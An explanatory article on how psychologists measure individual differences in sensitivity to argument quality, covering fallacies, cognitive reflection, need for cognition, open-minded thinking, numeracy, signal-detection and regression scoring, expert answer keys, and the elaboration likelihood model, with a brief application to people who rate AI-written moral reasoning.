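# Individual differences in sensitivity to argument quality

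## What argument quality is and which traits are thought to track it

Sensitivity to argument quality is the extent to which a person rates strong arguments above weak ones, even when both reach the same conclusion. Psychologists study it as part of reasoning and persuasion, and they take their idea of a good argument from philosophers. Much of the research looks for traits that explain why people differ. The main candidates are cognitive reflection (checking a first answer before trusting it), need for cognition (enjoying effortful thought), actively open-minded thinking (looking for evidence against one's own view) and numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities). The topic has recently gained practical importance because developers and researchers ask people to rate moral reasoning written by AI systems and need to know whose ratings to trust.

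### Truth, validity, support and persuasion

An argument consists of a claim, called the conclusion, and the reasons someone offers for it, called the premises. For example, an argument that doctors should tell patients about mistakes in their treatment can succeed or fail in four separate ways.

One is whether the conclusion is true. If doctors really should own up, then every argument for owning up has a true conclusion, the careful ones and the silly ones alike. (Philosophers dispute whether moral claims can be true in the way that claims about roses can. Anyone who doubts it can read "defensible" for "true".)

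An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. This argument is valid: doctors should do whatever most patients want; most patients want doctors to tell them about mistakes; so doctors should tell patients about mistakes. It is still a poor argument, because the first premise is false. Many patients with a cold, for example, want antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus.

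An argument can also be invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) gives the example that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. If "roses" is replaced with "steam engines", the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. An argument about the medical case can have the same form. Everything doctors ought to do builds trust, and telling patients about mistakes builds trust, so doctors ought to tell patients about mistakes. This argument is invalid too, because remembering a patient's birthday also builds trust, and doctors have no duty to do that.

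Argument quality, or strength, is how well an argument's reasons support its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true or anyone is persuaded. For example, one could argue that doctors should tell patients about mistakes because a patient who does not know about a mistake cannot get treatment for its effects and cannot sensibly decide whether to let the same surgeon operate again. This argument is invalid, because both reasons could be true of a patient who has asked not to know without the conclusion being true. But the reasons are credible and relevant, and they support the conclusion strongly. Unlike validity, which is all or nothing, support comes in degrees, and most everyday arguments support their conclusions without being valid.

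Someone can also argue well for the other side, that doctors should keep harmless mistakes to themselves. Such mistakes call for no further treatment, so telling a frightened patient about one gives him nothing to act on, and it may put him off care he needs. A fair judge could rate this argument and the previous one as equally strong, even though a doctor who has made a harmless mistake cannot act on both.

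Finally, persuasiveness is an argument's power to change people's minds, and it depends on the audience as much as on the argument. "My father died because a surgeon kept quiet" may persuade people who are unmoved by the point about follow-up treatment, even though a single death is weak support for a rule about all doctors. Counting how many people an argument persuades therefore doesn't measure its quality, and a rater who gives high marks to every essay she agrees with isn't judging quality either.

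### What makes an everyday argument weak

A weak argument gives reasons that are irrelevant, insufficient or misleading. It is a fallacy if it can still look convincing. Textbooks list dozens of types of fallacy, and a few examples about the doctors show how they arise.

In an *ad hominem* argument, the speaker attacks a person instead of the person's claim: "The surgeons who want to keep quiet are only protecting their incomes, so doctors should tell patients about mistakes." Even if the speaker is right about the surgeons' motives, they have no bearing on whether silence harms patients. In a slippery slope argument, the speaker predicts that a small step will end in disaster but doesn't support the steps in between: "Let doctors hide one slip and they will soon be forging death certificates." Forged certificates would matter, so the reason is relevant, but the speaker hasn't shown that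 they are likely. A false dilemma misleads by leaving out options: "Either doctors confess everything or patients can never trust them." A hospital could, for example, disclose every mistake that did harm and keep a record of the rest for any patient who asks.

Whether an argument is a fallacy depends on more than its form. A surgeon's financial interest becomes relevant when the surgeon's word is the only evidence. A warning about later consequences is a good argument if there is evidence for each step. Someone evaluating an argument therefore has to make some effort to work out how each reason bears on the claim. It is much easier to ask whether the conclusion sounds right, and a reader who already thinks that doctors should admit their mistakes will find little to object to in the conclusions of the attack on the surgeon or the slippery slope.

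### The four traits and how researchers measure them

*Cognitive reflection* is the tendency to check the first answer that comes to mind and override it if it is wrong. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to measure it. The test consists of three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, the task is to find the price of a ball that is a dollar cheaper than a bat, when buying both comes to $1.10. Many people first think of 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

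The CRT is a performance test scored by the number of correct answers, from 0 to 3. Among Frederick's 3,428 respondents, most of them students, the average was 1.24. A third solved none of the problems and 17 percent solved all three. Frederick also had evidence that the wrong answer comes to mind first. Respondents who wrote "5 cents" had often crossed out "10 cents" beside it, but no one had crossed out "5 cents" in favor of "10 cents". Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who got it right guessed 62 percent, as one would expect if only the second group had noticed the trap. People did far better on a similar problem, about a banana and a bagel that together cost 37 cents, which invites more calculation. The CRT still takes some arithmetic, and researchers dispute how much it measures reflection and how much it measures numeracy.

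Reflective people might be expected to judge arguments well because fallacies resemble the bat-and-ball problem. A fallacy seems convincing at first. If spotting it requires doubting that impression and looking again, then people who do this on the bat-and-ball problem may also do it with arguments. But the comparison could fail, because some people may see at once that a slippery slope is far-fetched and so have no mistaken first impression to correct.

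*Need for cognition* is the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a self-report questionnaire. *Need for Cognition*, a reference page from the UBC Sauder business school, lists the sample statements "I prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic of me) to 5 (extremely characteristic of me). The second statement is reverse-scored, so agreeing with it lowers the total.

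The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty built the original need for cognition scale. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018), they wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that distinguished university teachers from assembly-line workers. A later 18-item version correlates .95 with the 34-item one, and Coelho and colleagues shortened it to six items. Need for cognition should help people judge arguments because following an argument of several hundred words takes effort, and readers who dislike that effort may rely on the author's credentials or confident tone instead. Readers who are willing to make the effort may still judge the argument poorly.

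*Actively open-minded thinking* (AOT) is the disposition to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. The psychologist Jonathan Baron named it in the 1980s, and Stanovich, Toplak and colleagues have worked for more than 25 years on a questionnaire to measure it. A typical early item is "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Another, which is reverse-scored, is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." The version they now recommend has 13 items, each rated on a six-point agreement scale with no neutral midpoint.

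AOT is thus also a self-report, but it differs slightly from need for cognition because many of its items concern how people ought to think, and someone can sincerely endorse a standard without meeting it. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that high scorers have a greater tendency towards cognitive decoupling, which means setting aside a belief long enough to work out what would follow if something else were true. In theory, judging arguments well requires this. For example, someone convinced that doctors must always confess their mistakes has to suspend that conviction to see that the argument for staying silent about harmless ones has some merit.

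*Numeracy* is skill in understanding and using numbers, proportions and probabilities. Some researchers ask people to rate their own skill, but most use performance tests. One of the best known is the Berlin Numeracy Test, which Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) developed in *Measuring Risk Literacy*. Its first problem describes a town of 1,000 people. Of the 500 who sing in a choir, 100 are men; of the 500 who do not, 300 are men. The task is to find the probability that a man picked at random sings in the choir. There are 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25 percent. A person who divides 100 by 500 instead gets 20 percent, which is the share of choir members who are men.

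The paper version of the test has four problems and is scored from 0 to 4. A computer version selects two or three problems based on the person's answers so far and takes under three minutes. Cokely and colleagues deliberately made their test hard. The educated adults in their sample averaged 9.7 on an older 11-item test, which left little room to distinguish good performers from very good ones.

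Numeracy matters for judging arguments because reasons often involve figures, including in ethics. Suppose a hospital manager argues that honesty invites lawsuits, because 80 percent of the patients who sued had been told about the mistake in their care. The hospital had told 1,000 patients about mistakes, and 40 of them sued. It had kept quiet with another 100, and 10 of them found out and sued. The manager's figure is correct, since 40 of the 50 patients who sued had been told. But only 4 percent of the patients who were told sued, compared with 10 percent of those who weren't. The manager has made the choir mistake, and a numerate listener is more likely to catch it. Numeracy doesn't help in this way with the false dilemma, which involves no calculation.

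### How the traits differ from cognitive ability

Cognitive ability is general intellectual capacity, as measured by intelligence tests or scholastic aptitude tests such as the American SAT. The four traits may just be cognitive ability under other names. If so, an intelligence test would be enough to select good judges of argument quality.

Stanovich and Toplak distinguish capacities from thinking dispositions. Capacities, such as working memory and speed of perception, limit what a person can do. Dispositions are habits, such as collecting information before deciding or matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. More capacity is always welcome, but a person can have too much of a disposition, since someone who reflects without end never reaches a decision.

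Ordinary test conditions favour capacity. Stanovich and Toplak point out that intelligence test items contain no lure towards a wrong answer and that the instructions make clear what to do. A reader of an argument is not told which step is weak, or whether any step is. The CRT is closer to the reader's situation. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* argues that the test captures people's reluctance to exert mental effort in a way that intelligence tests do not, and that it does so from their behaviour rather than from self-report.

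The correlations support the distinction, though unevenly. Frederick found that CRT scores correlated .43 with the Wonderlic, a 12-minute ability test that employers use, and .44 with the SAT. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is a little under a fifth for each of these tests. The true overlap may well be larger, because many of the respondents came from selective universities, where ability varies less than in the population, and the CRT, with only three items, is a coarse measure.

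Need for cognition is only modestly related to intelligence. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, pooled the available studies of need for cognition and of a nearly identical trait. The correlation with general intelligence was .23, or about 5 percent of the variation. It was .18 with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and .26 with crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge. The correlation with inhibition, the capacity to hold back a dominant response, was close to zero (.04). People who enjoy thinking are evidently not much better than others at stopping a first response, which fits the modest correlation of .22 that Frederick found between need for cognition and the CRT.

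Stanovich and Toplak report that an earlier 30-item version of their AOT scale correlated with all 20 parts of a long test of rational thinking and improved prediction of 17 of them beyond cognitive ability alone. Their group's first studies, in the 1990s, found that AOT scores also predicted how well people of equal measured cognitive ability evaluated arguments.

Numeracy is the hardest of the four traits to separate from ability because it is itself a skill. Scores on the Berlin test correlated .53 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence, and .56 with the CRT. Cokely and colleagues also asked participants to interpret everyday claims about risk, such as weather forecasts and the benefits of cancer screening. Numeracy predicted success with a standardized coefficient of .34 on its own and .31 after controlling for Raven's scores, so intelligence explained very little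 of the advantage. Because the claims were about numbers, the result may not apply to arguments without them.

### Rating moral reasoning without an answer key

An evaluator is a person who rates an AI system's output. Developers use these ratings to compare and train models, so an evaluator who mistakes fluent reasoning for good reasoning can pass that mistake on to the system. In mathematics, it is easy to check evaluators by comparing their ratings with the right answer. Measurement researchers call such an independent standard a criterion. When a doctor asks a chatbot whether to tell a patient about a harmless error, there is no agreed right answer to use as a criterion.

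The best substitute so far is expert opinion about the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) contains 1,000 moral scenarios, each assumed to allow several defensible conclusions. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote checklists, one for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each checklist. The checklists contain 23,018 points that good reasoning should include or avoid, each weighted by importance.

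Chiu and colleagues then tested whether the checklists track quality or merely favour certain conclusions. For 30 scenarios, six experts each wrote weak, middling and strong reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion. Five others wrote strong reasoning for the opposite conclusion, and a language model scored all of it against the checklists. Strong reasoning averaged 0.53 for the assigned conclusions and 0.55 for the opposite ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, because the first group's conclusions were assigned at random, checklists that favoured certain conclusions would have helped both groups about equally often, and the averages would have been level anyway. Stronger evidence is that weak, middling and strong reasoning for the same conclusion received significantly different scores, which the conclusion alone cannot explain.

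Even so, the experts' lists are open to challenge. Zhu and Lazar (2026) reexamined them in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* after leading AI models had scored poorly against them. By their count, 44 percent of the human rubrics broke the project's own rule about how general they had to be. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, so the lists are far from a definitive standard. Zhu and Lazar also had 11 models write their own lists. Across 100 scenarios, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the experts' lists by 2.26 to 1. However, a longer list is not necessarily better, and language models did part of the matching.

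This is why evaluators' traits are of interest. The CRT takes a minute or two and the Berlin test about three, and people can take both before rating any arguments. Both tests have correct answers that people on opposite sides of a moral dispute can accept. It is an empirical question whether someone who solves the bat-and-ball problem is also a better judge of arguments about medical honesty, and answering it requires a way to score how well someone judges arguments.

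## How a person's sensitivity to argument quality is scored

To score a person's sensitivity, a researcher needs arguments of known quality and a rule for turning the person's ratings of them into a number. The rule has to separate sensitivity from leniency, the tendency to rate all arguments high. If a rater gives four points out of five to the argument that doctors who hide one mistake will soon be forging death certificates, that single rating doesn't show whether she missed the gap in the reasoning or gives nearly every argument four points.

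### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest method is to subtract a person's average rating of the weak arguments from their average rating of the strong ones. Suppose two people rate twenty arguments about medical honesty, ten strong and ten weak, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first gives the strong arguments 4.2 on average and the weak ones 2.7, while the second gives them 3.3 and 1.8. Both people score 1.5, because the first rates both kinds of argument 0.9 points higher and the subtraction removes that difference.

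The score still depends on how people use the rating scale. A cautious rater who stays between 2 and 4 can't score more than 2, even if she ranks all twenty arguments correctly. A generous rater who gives weak arguments a 4 can't rate strong ones more than a point higher.

Subtraction also makes scores less reliable. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. Suppose each of the two averages has a reliability of .70, and the averages correlate .40 across people because lenient raters are high on both. If the averages vary equally, the reliability of the difference is (.70 − .40) / (1 − .40) = .50. Reliability falls because leniency is itself a lasting difference between people, so when subtraction removes it, chance makes up a larger share of the remaining variation.

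### Signal detection

Signal detection theory measures a person's sensitivity using only a yes or no for each argument. H is the share of strong arguments she accepts, and F is the share of weak arguments she accepts. The theory assumes that each argument gives her an impression of its strength and that these impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for strong arguments centered higher. She accepts an argument if the impression exceeds her threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, and her leniency depends on where she sets the threshold.

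The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, 0.84 for 80 percent and −0.84 for 20 percent. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A d′ of 0 means the person accepts weak arguments as often as strong ones. The value of c is the distance from the midpoint between the two peaks to her threshold, and it is negative if she is lenient and positive if she is strict.

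Suppose evaluator A accepts 80 percent of the strong arguments and 40 percent of the weak ones, while evaluator B accepts 60 percent of the strong ones and 20 percent of the weak ones. A's d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10, and B's is 0.253 + 0.842, which is the same. But c is −0.29 for A and +0.29 for B. Either evaluator would judge a randomly chosen strong argument to be stronger than a randomly chosen weak one about 78 percent of the time. They differ only in how strong an argument must seem before they accept it.

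| Evaluator | Strong accepted | Weak accepted | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| C | 98% | 58% | 40 points | 1.85 | −1.13 |

B would wrongly score as the better judge in a study that scored only weak arguments, because B accepts half as many of them as A. A person who rejected every argument without reading it would get a perfect score. A Finnish study of 1,325 adults scored only responses to its 50 fallacies and used its 20 strong arguments as fillers. If people with some trait accept fewer fallacies in a study like that, they may be more sensitive to argument quality or just stricter about all arguments.

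Unequal numbers of strong and weak arguments can also make the proportion correct misleading. For the test in *The ability to evaluate arguments in scientific texts* (2019), Münchow, Richter and colleagues had university students read two psychology texts and classify each of 30 arguments, of which 20 were plausible and 10 implausible. A student who called every argument plausible would have been right two thirds of the time but would have had a d′ of zero, so the researchers reported d′ alongside the proportion correct. They also asked students to name the fallacy in each argument they had rejected. This is useful because a reader can reject a weak argument for a bad reason, such as disliking its conclusion.

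Evaluator C in the table has the same 40-point gap as the other two but a much higher d′. Near the end of a bell curve, a small change in the percentage accepted corresponds to a large change in position, so the step from 58 to 98 percent produces a larger d′ than the step from 40 to 80. Whether C is the best judge of the three depends on whether impressions of strength follow the assumed curves, which can't be determined from acceptance rates alone.

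The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann had people rate good and bad political arguments from 1 to 6 and tested whether people's ability to tell them apart varied with their belief in the claim. A linear model, which treats a one-point difference as the same anywhere on the scale, gave no evidence that it did. When the researchers split the same ratings into low and high and applied signal detection, they found that people discriminated better when they believed the claim more strongly. They suggest that the results differ because only the second analysis allows for a nonlinear relationship, and they leave open which measure is better.

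If a person accepts every strong argument on a short test, such as ten out of ten, z(H) is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of arguments, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95 percent. With this correction, the highest possible d′ is about 3.4 on a test with ten arguments of each kind and 4.7 on a test with fifty, so researchers can't directly compare top scores from tests of different lengths.

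### The Argument Evaluation Test

Neither of these methods accounts for what the rater already believes. If most of the strong arguments in a test happen to favour telling patients about mistakes, a rater who gives high marks to any argument for telling them will look sensitive to argument quality. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West designed the Argument Evaluation Test, published in 1997, to deal with this problem.

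The test has 23 items, each a short dialogue about a fictional man called Dale. Dale states a belief and gives a reason for it, a critic objects, and Dale replies. Test takers rate only the reply, as very weak, weak, strong or very strong (1 to 4). *How to test rationality?*, a discussion thread on The Philosophy Forum, reproduces one of the items. Dale wants the government to continue developing a fuel-efficient jet engine because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. The critic objects that finishing the project will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that $4 billion has already gone into it and that stopping would waste the money. Test takers are to assume that the critic's figure and Dale's are correct, so they judge only whether the reply meets the objection.

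Each person also states how far she agrees with Dale's original belief. Every item therefore supplies three numbers: her rating of the reply, her own prior belief, and a quality score from a panel of experts. The researchers then run a regression for that one person across the 23 items:

rating = constant + b₁ × expert quality + b₂ × prior belief

Her score is the weight on expert quality, standardized so that it doesn't depend on the units of the scale. Leniency affects only the constant and drops out. The standardized weight can be calculated from three correlations. If her ratings correlate r₁ with expert quality and r₂ with her beliefs, and expert quality correlates r₃ with her beliefs, the weight is:

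(r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

Suppose a person rates arguments purely by agreement, so her ratings match her beliefs exactly and r₂ is 1. If her beliefs happen to correlate .30 with expert quality, so will her ratings. The formula gives her a weight on quality of (.30 − 1 × .30) / (1 − .09), which is zero, although the .30 correlation alone would suggest modest sensitivity. A more typical rater might have beliefs that also correlate .30 with expert quality, but ratings that correlate .50 with expert quality and .40 with her beliefs. Her weight on quality is .42 and her weight on belief is .27.

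Standardizing also lets a cautious rater who uses only 2 and 3 score as high as someone who uses 1 and 4 in the same pattern. However, the score then reflects only how consistently a person orders strong and weak replies, and no longer how far apart she places them.

A person's weight on argument quality does not by itself show whether they have myside bias, which means judging arguments more favourably when they support one's own convictions. Two people can both have a weight of .42 on quality, and so be equally sensitive to it, while only one shows the bias, with a weight of .27 on belief where the other has none. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman, who used a Finnish version of the test in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, therefore went too far in describing it as a direct assessment of the absence of myside bias. Researchers studying myside bias need to report the belief weight as well.

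Another weakness is that 23 ratings are few for a regression. For the typical rater above, the standard error of the quality weight is about .19, so her true weight could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about .8. This much error is tolerable for estimating the average relationship between a trait and sensitivity across hundreds of people, but it makes the scores a poor basis for ranking two individuals.

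### Where the right answers come from

All three methods need a criterion for telling strong arguments from weak ones. Researchers take it from rules of good reasoning, from experts or from a test audience.

Researchers who score by rules write arguments with known flaws. Münchow and colleagues put circular reasoning, false dichotomies, overgeneralizations and other standard errors in their psychology texts. They had to drop one argument meant to be plausible because readers could read its wording as a fallacy. Deans-Browne and Singmann used good arguments that explained their conclusions and bad ones that contained a fallacy and offered no explanation. A rater could do well on these by checking whether an explanation was present, without judging its quality.

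Experts can catch such problems before the study begins. For a Finnish experiment with 58 volunteers, three scholars of argumentation and philosophy independently rated 63 intended fallacies and 57 intended reasonable arguments from −2 (clearly a fallacy) to +2 (a strong argument). The researchers excluded an argument from the main analysis if any expert rated it 0 or if one expert put it on the opposite side of zero from the others. This left 53 of the fallacies but only 29 of the reasonable arguments, apparently because experts find it easier to agree that an argument is bad than that it is good. One of the excluded arguments was that a law should not pass because most members of parliament oppose it.

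Strict screening gives a defensible answer key, but it removes the arguments on which careful people disagree. The volunteers in that experiment made very few errors on the remaining arguments, so their scores can't reveal much about who is better at judging them. Someone evaluating AI-written moral reasoning will mostly meet the kind of arguments that the screening removed.

The third approach, which persuasion researchers have relied on heavily, is to pretest arguments on an audience and call them strong if they mostly prompt favourable thoughts. This measures persuasiveness, which is not the same as quality. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002), many of these researchers reused Petty and Cacioppo's materials, so any flaw in those materials carries over to their studies.

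### What happens when the experts disagree

Stanovich and West kept items on which experts differed. They used the median rating of eight experts as the objective index of each item's quality, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *How to test rationality?*. The median for Dale's reply about the jet engine was 1.5. Test takers gave it an average rating of 1.93, according to another passage quoted in the thread.

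The median of eight ratings is halfway between the fourth and fifth when they are put in order. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 4, a median of 1.5 means that exactly four experts chose "very weak" and the other four chose something higher. Some items have a median of 2.5, which means that four experts thought the reply weak or very weak and four thought it strong or very strong. The key for those items is a value that no expert gave and no test-taker can choose.

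A contributor to *How to test rationality?* objects that the jet engine item has a right answer, 1, because the $4 billion can't be recovered and finishing the project means spending over $2 billion to save $1.5 billion. Another contributor replies that cancelling a project two-thirds complete could hurt the people responsible. But Dale doesn't mention this, so it can't strengthen his reply. The objection looks correct, though it has little effect on the item's scoring, because the regression depends on the pattern across all 23 items and 1.5 is still near the bottom of the scale. An even split between weak and strong is more harmful, because an evaluator who sees that the reply is weak gets no credit for it.

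Averaging the ratings of more experts reduces the effect of random disagreement. If the ratings of any two experts correlate .40, one expert's ratings have a reliability of .40, the average of three has .67 and the average of eight has .84. Adding experts doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Eight philosophers who all favour disclosure might agree closely that a good argument for silence is weak, and their agreement would make the scoring key look sound. For moral arguments, a panel should therefore include experts with opposing convictions. The MoReBench checklists offer less protection against shared mistakes because each had only one author and one reviewer, and nobody knows how different a checklist would have been if the reviewer had written it.

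### How unreliable tests shrink correlations

Once researchers have a sensitivity score for each person, they correlate it with traits such as cognitive reflection. Chance errors in either measure make the correlation look weaker than it is. This effect is called attenuation, and if the errors in the two measures are unrelated, its size is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

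Researchers usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when a test's items agree more closely with one another. In the large Finnish study, a five-item test of cognitive reflection had an alpha of .57. If the true correlation between reflection and sensitivity were .50 and the argument test had a reliability of .80, the observed correlation would be about .50 × √(.57 × .80) = .34. The variation the two measures share would fall from 25 percent to 11 percent.

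Many argument tests have reliabilities below .80. Münchow and colleagues report alphas of .56 for classifying plausible arguments and .54 for classifying implausible ones. With a reliability of .54, a true correlation of .50 would appear as .28. Twenty-two students took their test again after 13 months, and the two sets of scores correlated .60, but with so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .25 to .8.

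Attenuation also distorts comparisons between traits. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman found an alpha of .83 for the original 41-item questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, .75 for their 17-item version and .61 for a 7-item one. Suppose open-mindedness and reflection both have a true correlation of .50 with sensitivity, and the argument test again has a reliability of .80. The 41-item questionnaire would correlate .41 with the argument test, and the five-item reflection test would correlate .34. A reader might conclude that open-mindedness matters more, when the only difference is that one test is longer. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman considered some of their own correlations with other measures likely to be too low, because some of their subscales had only three items and alphas as low as .43.

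Researchers can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. In the first example, .34 / .675 recovers the true correlation of .50. The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimates are. If a test's items draw on several skills, alpha can understate how repeatable the total score is, and the corrected correlation will be too high.

A corrected correlation is also the wrong figure to use when choosing evaluators, because an employer has only the applicants' actual scores. In the Finnish study, scores on the five reflection problems had a standard deviation of 1.26. With a reliability of .57, the standard deviation of the chance error is 1.26 × √(1 − .57), or about 0.8 problems. Someone who solves three of the five could easily have solved two or four from another, equally hard set. Using ten problems of the same kind would raise the reliability to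 about .73.

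## Need for cognition and attention to the merits of a message

Psychologists linked need for cognition to argument quality in the early 1980s, two decades before the CRT existed. They were trying to explain why persuasion experiments gave conflicting results. An expert author, for example, made a message more persuasive in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally made it less persuasive. As part of the explanation, they proposed that people who enjoy thinking give a message more thought than others do.

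### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want correct opinions but can't examine every message they receive. Whether they examine a particular message depends on their motivation and ability. People are more motivated if the topic affects them personally or if they have a high need for cognition. They are more able if they know the subject and less able if something distracts them.

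A reader with enough motivation and ability takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. She compares each reason with what she already knows and forms her own thoughts, some favourable to the proposal and some not. If most are favourable, she moves towards the proposal. Bad reasons give her more to object to, so the quality of the argument affects her attitude. A reader who lacks motivation or ability takes the peripheral route and relies on a cue, such as the author's expertise or the number of arguments. Most reading falls somewhere between these extremes. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the author's expertise made less difference to people's attitudes where the quality of the arguments made more, which is evidence of a trade-off between the two routes.

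Suppose a famous surgeon publishes a badly reasoned essay on why doctors should keep quiet about their mistakes. The model predicts that the essay will put off a reader who enjoys thinking, while a reader who doesn't may accept it because the surgeon is famous. A good essay might have convinced both. The model therefore predicts that argument quality matters more to people with a high need for cognition, but not that they are easier or harder to persuade in general.

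### The comprehensive exam

Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested this prediction in 1983. Their students read arguments for a proposal to make undergraduates pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, students high in need for cognition favoured the exam more after strong arguments than after weak ones, and students low in it were less sensitive to the difference.

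Statisticians call this pattern an interaction. Suppose that, on a nine-point scale of support for the exam, the high scorers average 6 after strong arguments and 4 after weak ones, while the low scorers average 5.5 and 4.5. The gap is two points for the high scorers and one point for the low scorers, and the interaction is the one-point difference between those gaps. Both groups average 5 across the two kinds of argument, so neither is easier to persuade overall.

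Petty and Cacioppo published nine strong arguments and nine weak ones for the exam. One strong argument is that, in a five-year study at Duke University, grades rose by 31 percent after the exam was introduced, compared with 8 percent at similar universities without it. The weak arguments include the claims that the exam would make students more anxious and that parents would support it.

In these experiments, each student usually reads only one version of the message, so researchers can compare groups but can't calculate a sensitivity score for any individual. Attitudes towards a proposal are also an indirect measure of how well someone judges the arguments for it, because a student can see that the case for an exam is strong and still not want to sit it.

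Later studies support the link between need for cognition and close reading. Briñol and Petty report in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change* that people who score high on the trait consistently put more effort into examining persuasive messages. In experiments where pairs had to reach a joint decision, high scorers were also better at producing valid arguments for their own views.

However, low scorers also read closely when they have a reason to. Briñol and Petty report that low scorers examine the arguments if the topic affects them personally, the content surprises them or they suspect that the author is untrustworthy. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) describe an experiment in which some readers saw an author take a position they hadn't expected from him. These readers trusted him more, and the strength of his arguments affected their attitudes less. The effect was clearest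 among people low in need for cognition, who apparently stopped checking the arguments once they trusted the author.

Carpenter pooled earlier experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions* (2015) and found that strong arguments generally persuade people more than weak ones. This finding doesn't show how much need for cognition contributes, because personal relevance and freedom from distraction should also make people read closely. Its usefulness also depends on how well the original studies defined a strong argument.

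### Strong by definition

Petty and Cacioppo defined strong messages as those that, in pretests, prompted mostly favourable thoughts in people asked to think about them. O'Keefe objects in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that this definition includes no independent standard of good argument. If a strong message is one that persuades people who think about it, then the finding that strong messages persuade such people follows from the definition. In an earlier book, O'Keefe compared such a result to finding that bachelors are unmarried. A failed prediction wouldn't count against the theory either, since researchers could always conclude that the messages hadn't been strong and weak after all.

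The objection is right about the general claim, but the result on need for cognition is still informative. The pretest established how people respond when they think about a message, but not which people will think about it without being told to. The students who said they enjoyed thinking could have read as carelessly as everyone else, and the experiment showed that they didn't, so it is evidence about effort. For it to also be evidence that these students recognize good reasons, the messages that did well in the pretest must have contained good reasons.

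Petty and Cacioppo could reply that they wanted to measure effort. They used the difference between people's responses to strong and weak messages to gauge how closely people had read them, and they acknowledged that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious". This method only requires messages that careful readers will react to differently. It becomes a problem when someone cites the same experiments as evidence about who can judge an argument.

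The model's definition of an argument makes this worse. Petty and Cacioppo count as an argument any information that bears on what a particular person considers important. They discuss an experiment by Snyder and DeBono in which people saw advertisements that stressed either a product's image or its qualities. One coffee advertisement promised a cozy evening, and another listed the coffee's flavours. People who cared a lot about the impression they made on others were willing to pay more for products when the advertisements stressed image. Petty and Cacioppo accept that these people were taking the central route, since image was part of what they wanted from the product. That is reasonable for coffee, but a cozy picture of a doctor and a patient gives no reason to think doctors should admit their mistakes.

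### Were the strong arguments really better?

O'Keefe thought that the strong messages were better argued, even though the researchers hadn't chosen them for that reason. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* tested this on the 18 exam arguments. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, asked a set of critical questions about each argument, such as whether the grades at Duke could have risen for some other reason. About 90 percent of the answers for the strong arguments were favourable and 3 percent unfavourable, compared with 71 and 25 percent for the weak ones. The rest were neutral. The arguments selected as strong in the pretest were therefore better, at least by these judges' standards.

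But the arguments also differed in how attractive their promised effects were. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) asked people how likely the exam was to have each claimed effect and how desirable that effect would be. Ratings of the strong and weak arguments differed only in desirability. The two judges had found both unattractive outcomes and gaps in the reasoning, so the most likely explanation is that ordinary readers noticed the outcomes but missed the gaps.

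Rejecting an argument because its promised outcome is unattractive takes little skill. If someone argues for an exam by saying it will make students anxious, a reader can dismiss the argument without examining any evidence. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) reviews the weak arguments used in persuasion studies and finds that some of them promised consequences that were irrelevant to the participants or that participants didn't want, the latter being in effect arguments for the other side. People who scored high on need for cognition may have responded more to the difference between strong and weak messages simply because they paid enough attention to notice what the arguments promised.

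### When the flaw is in the reasoning

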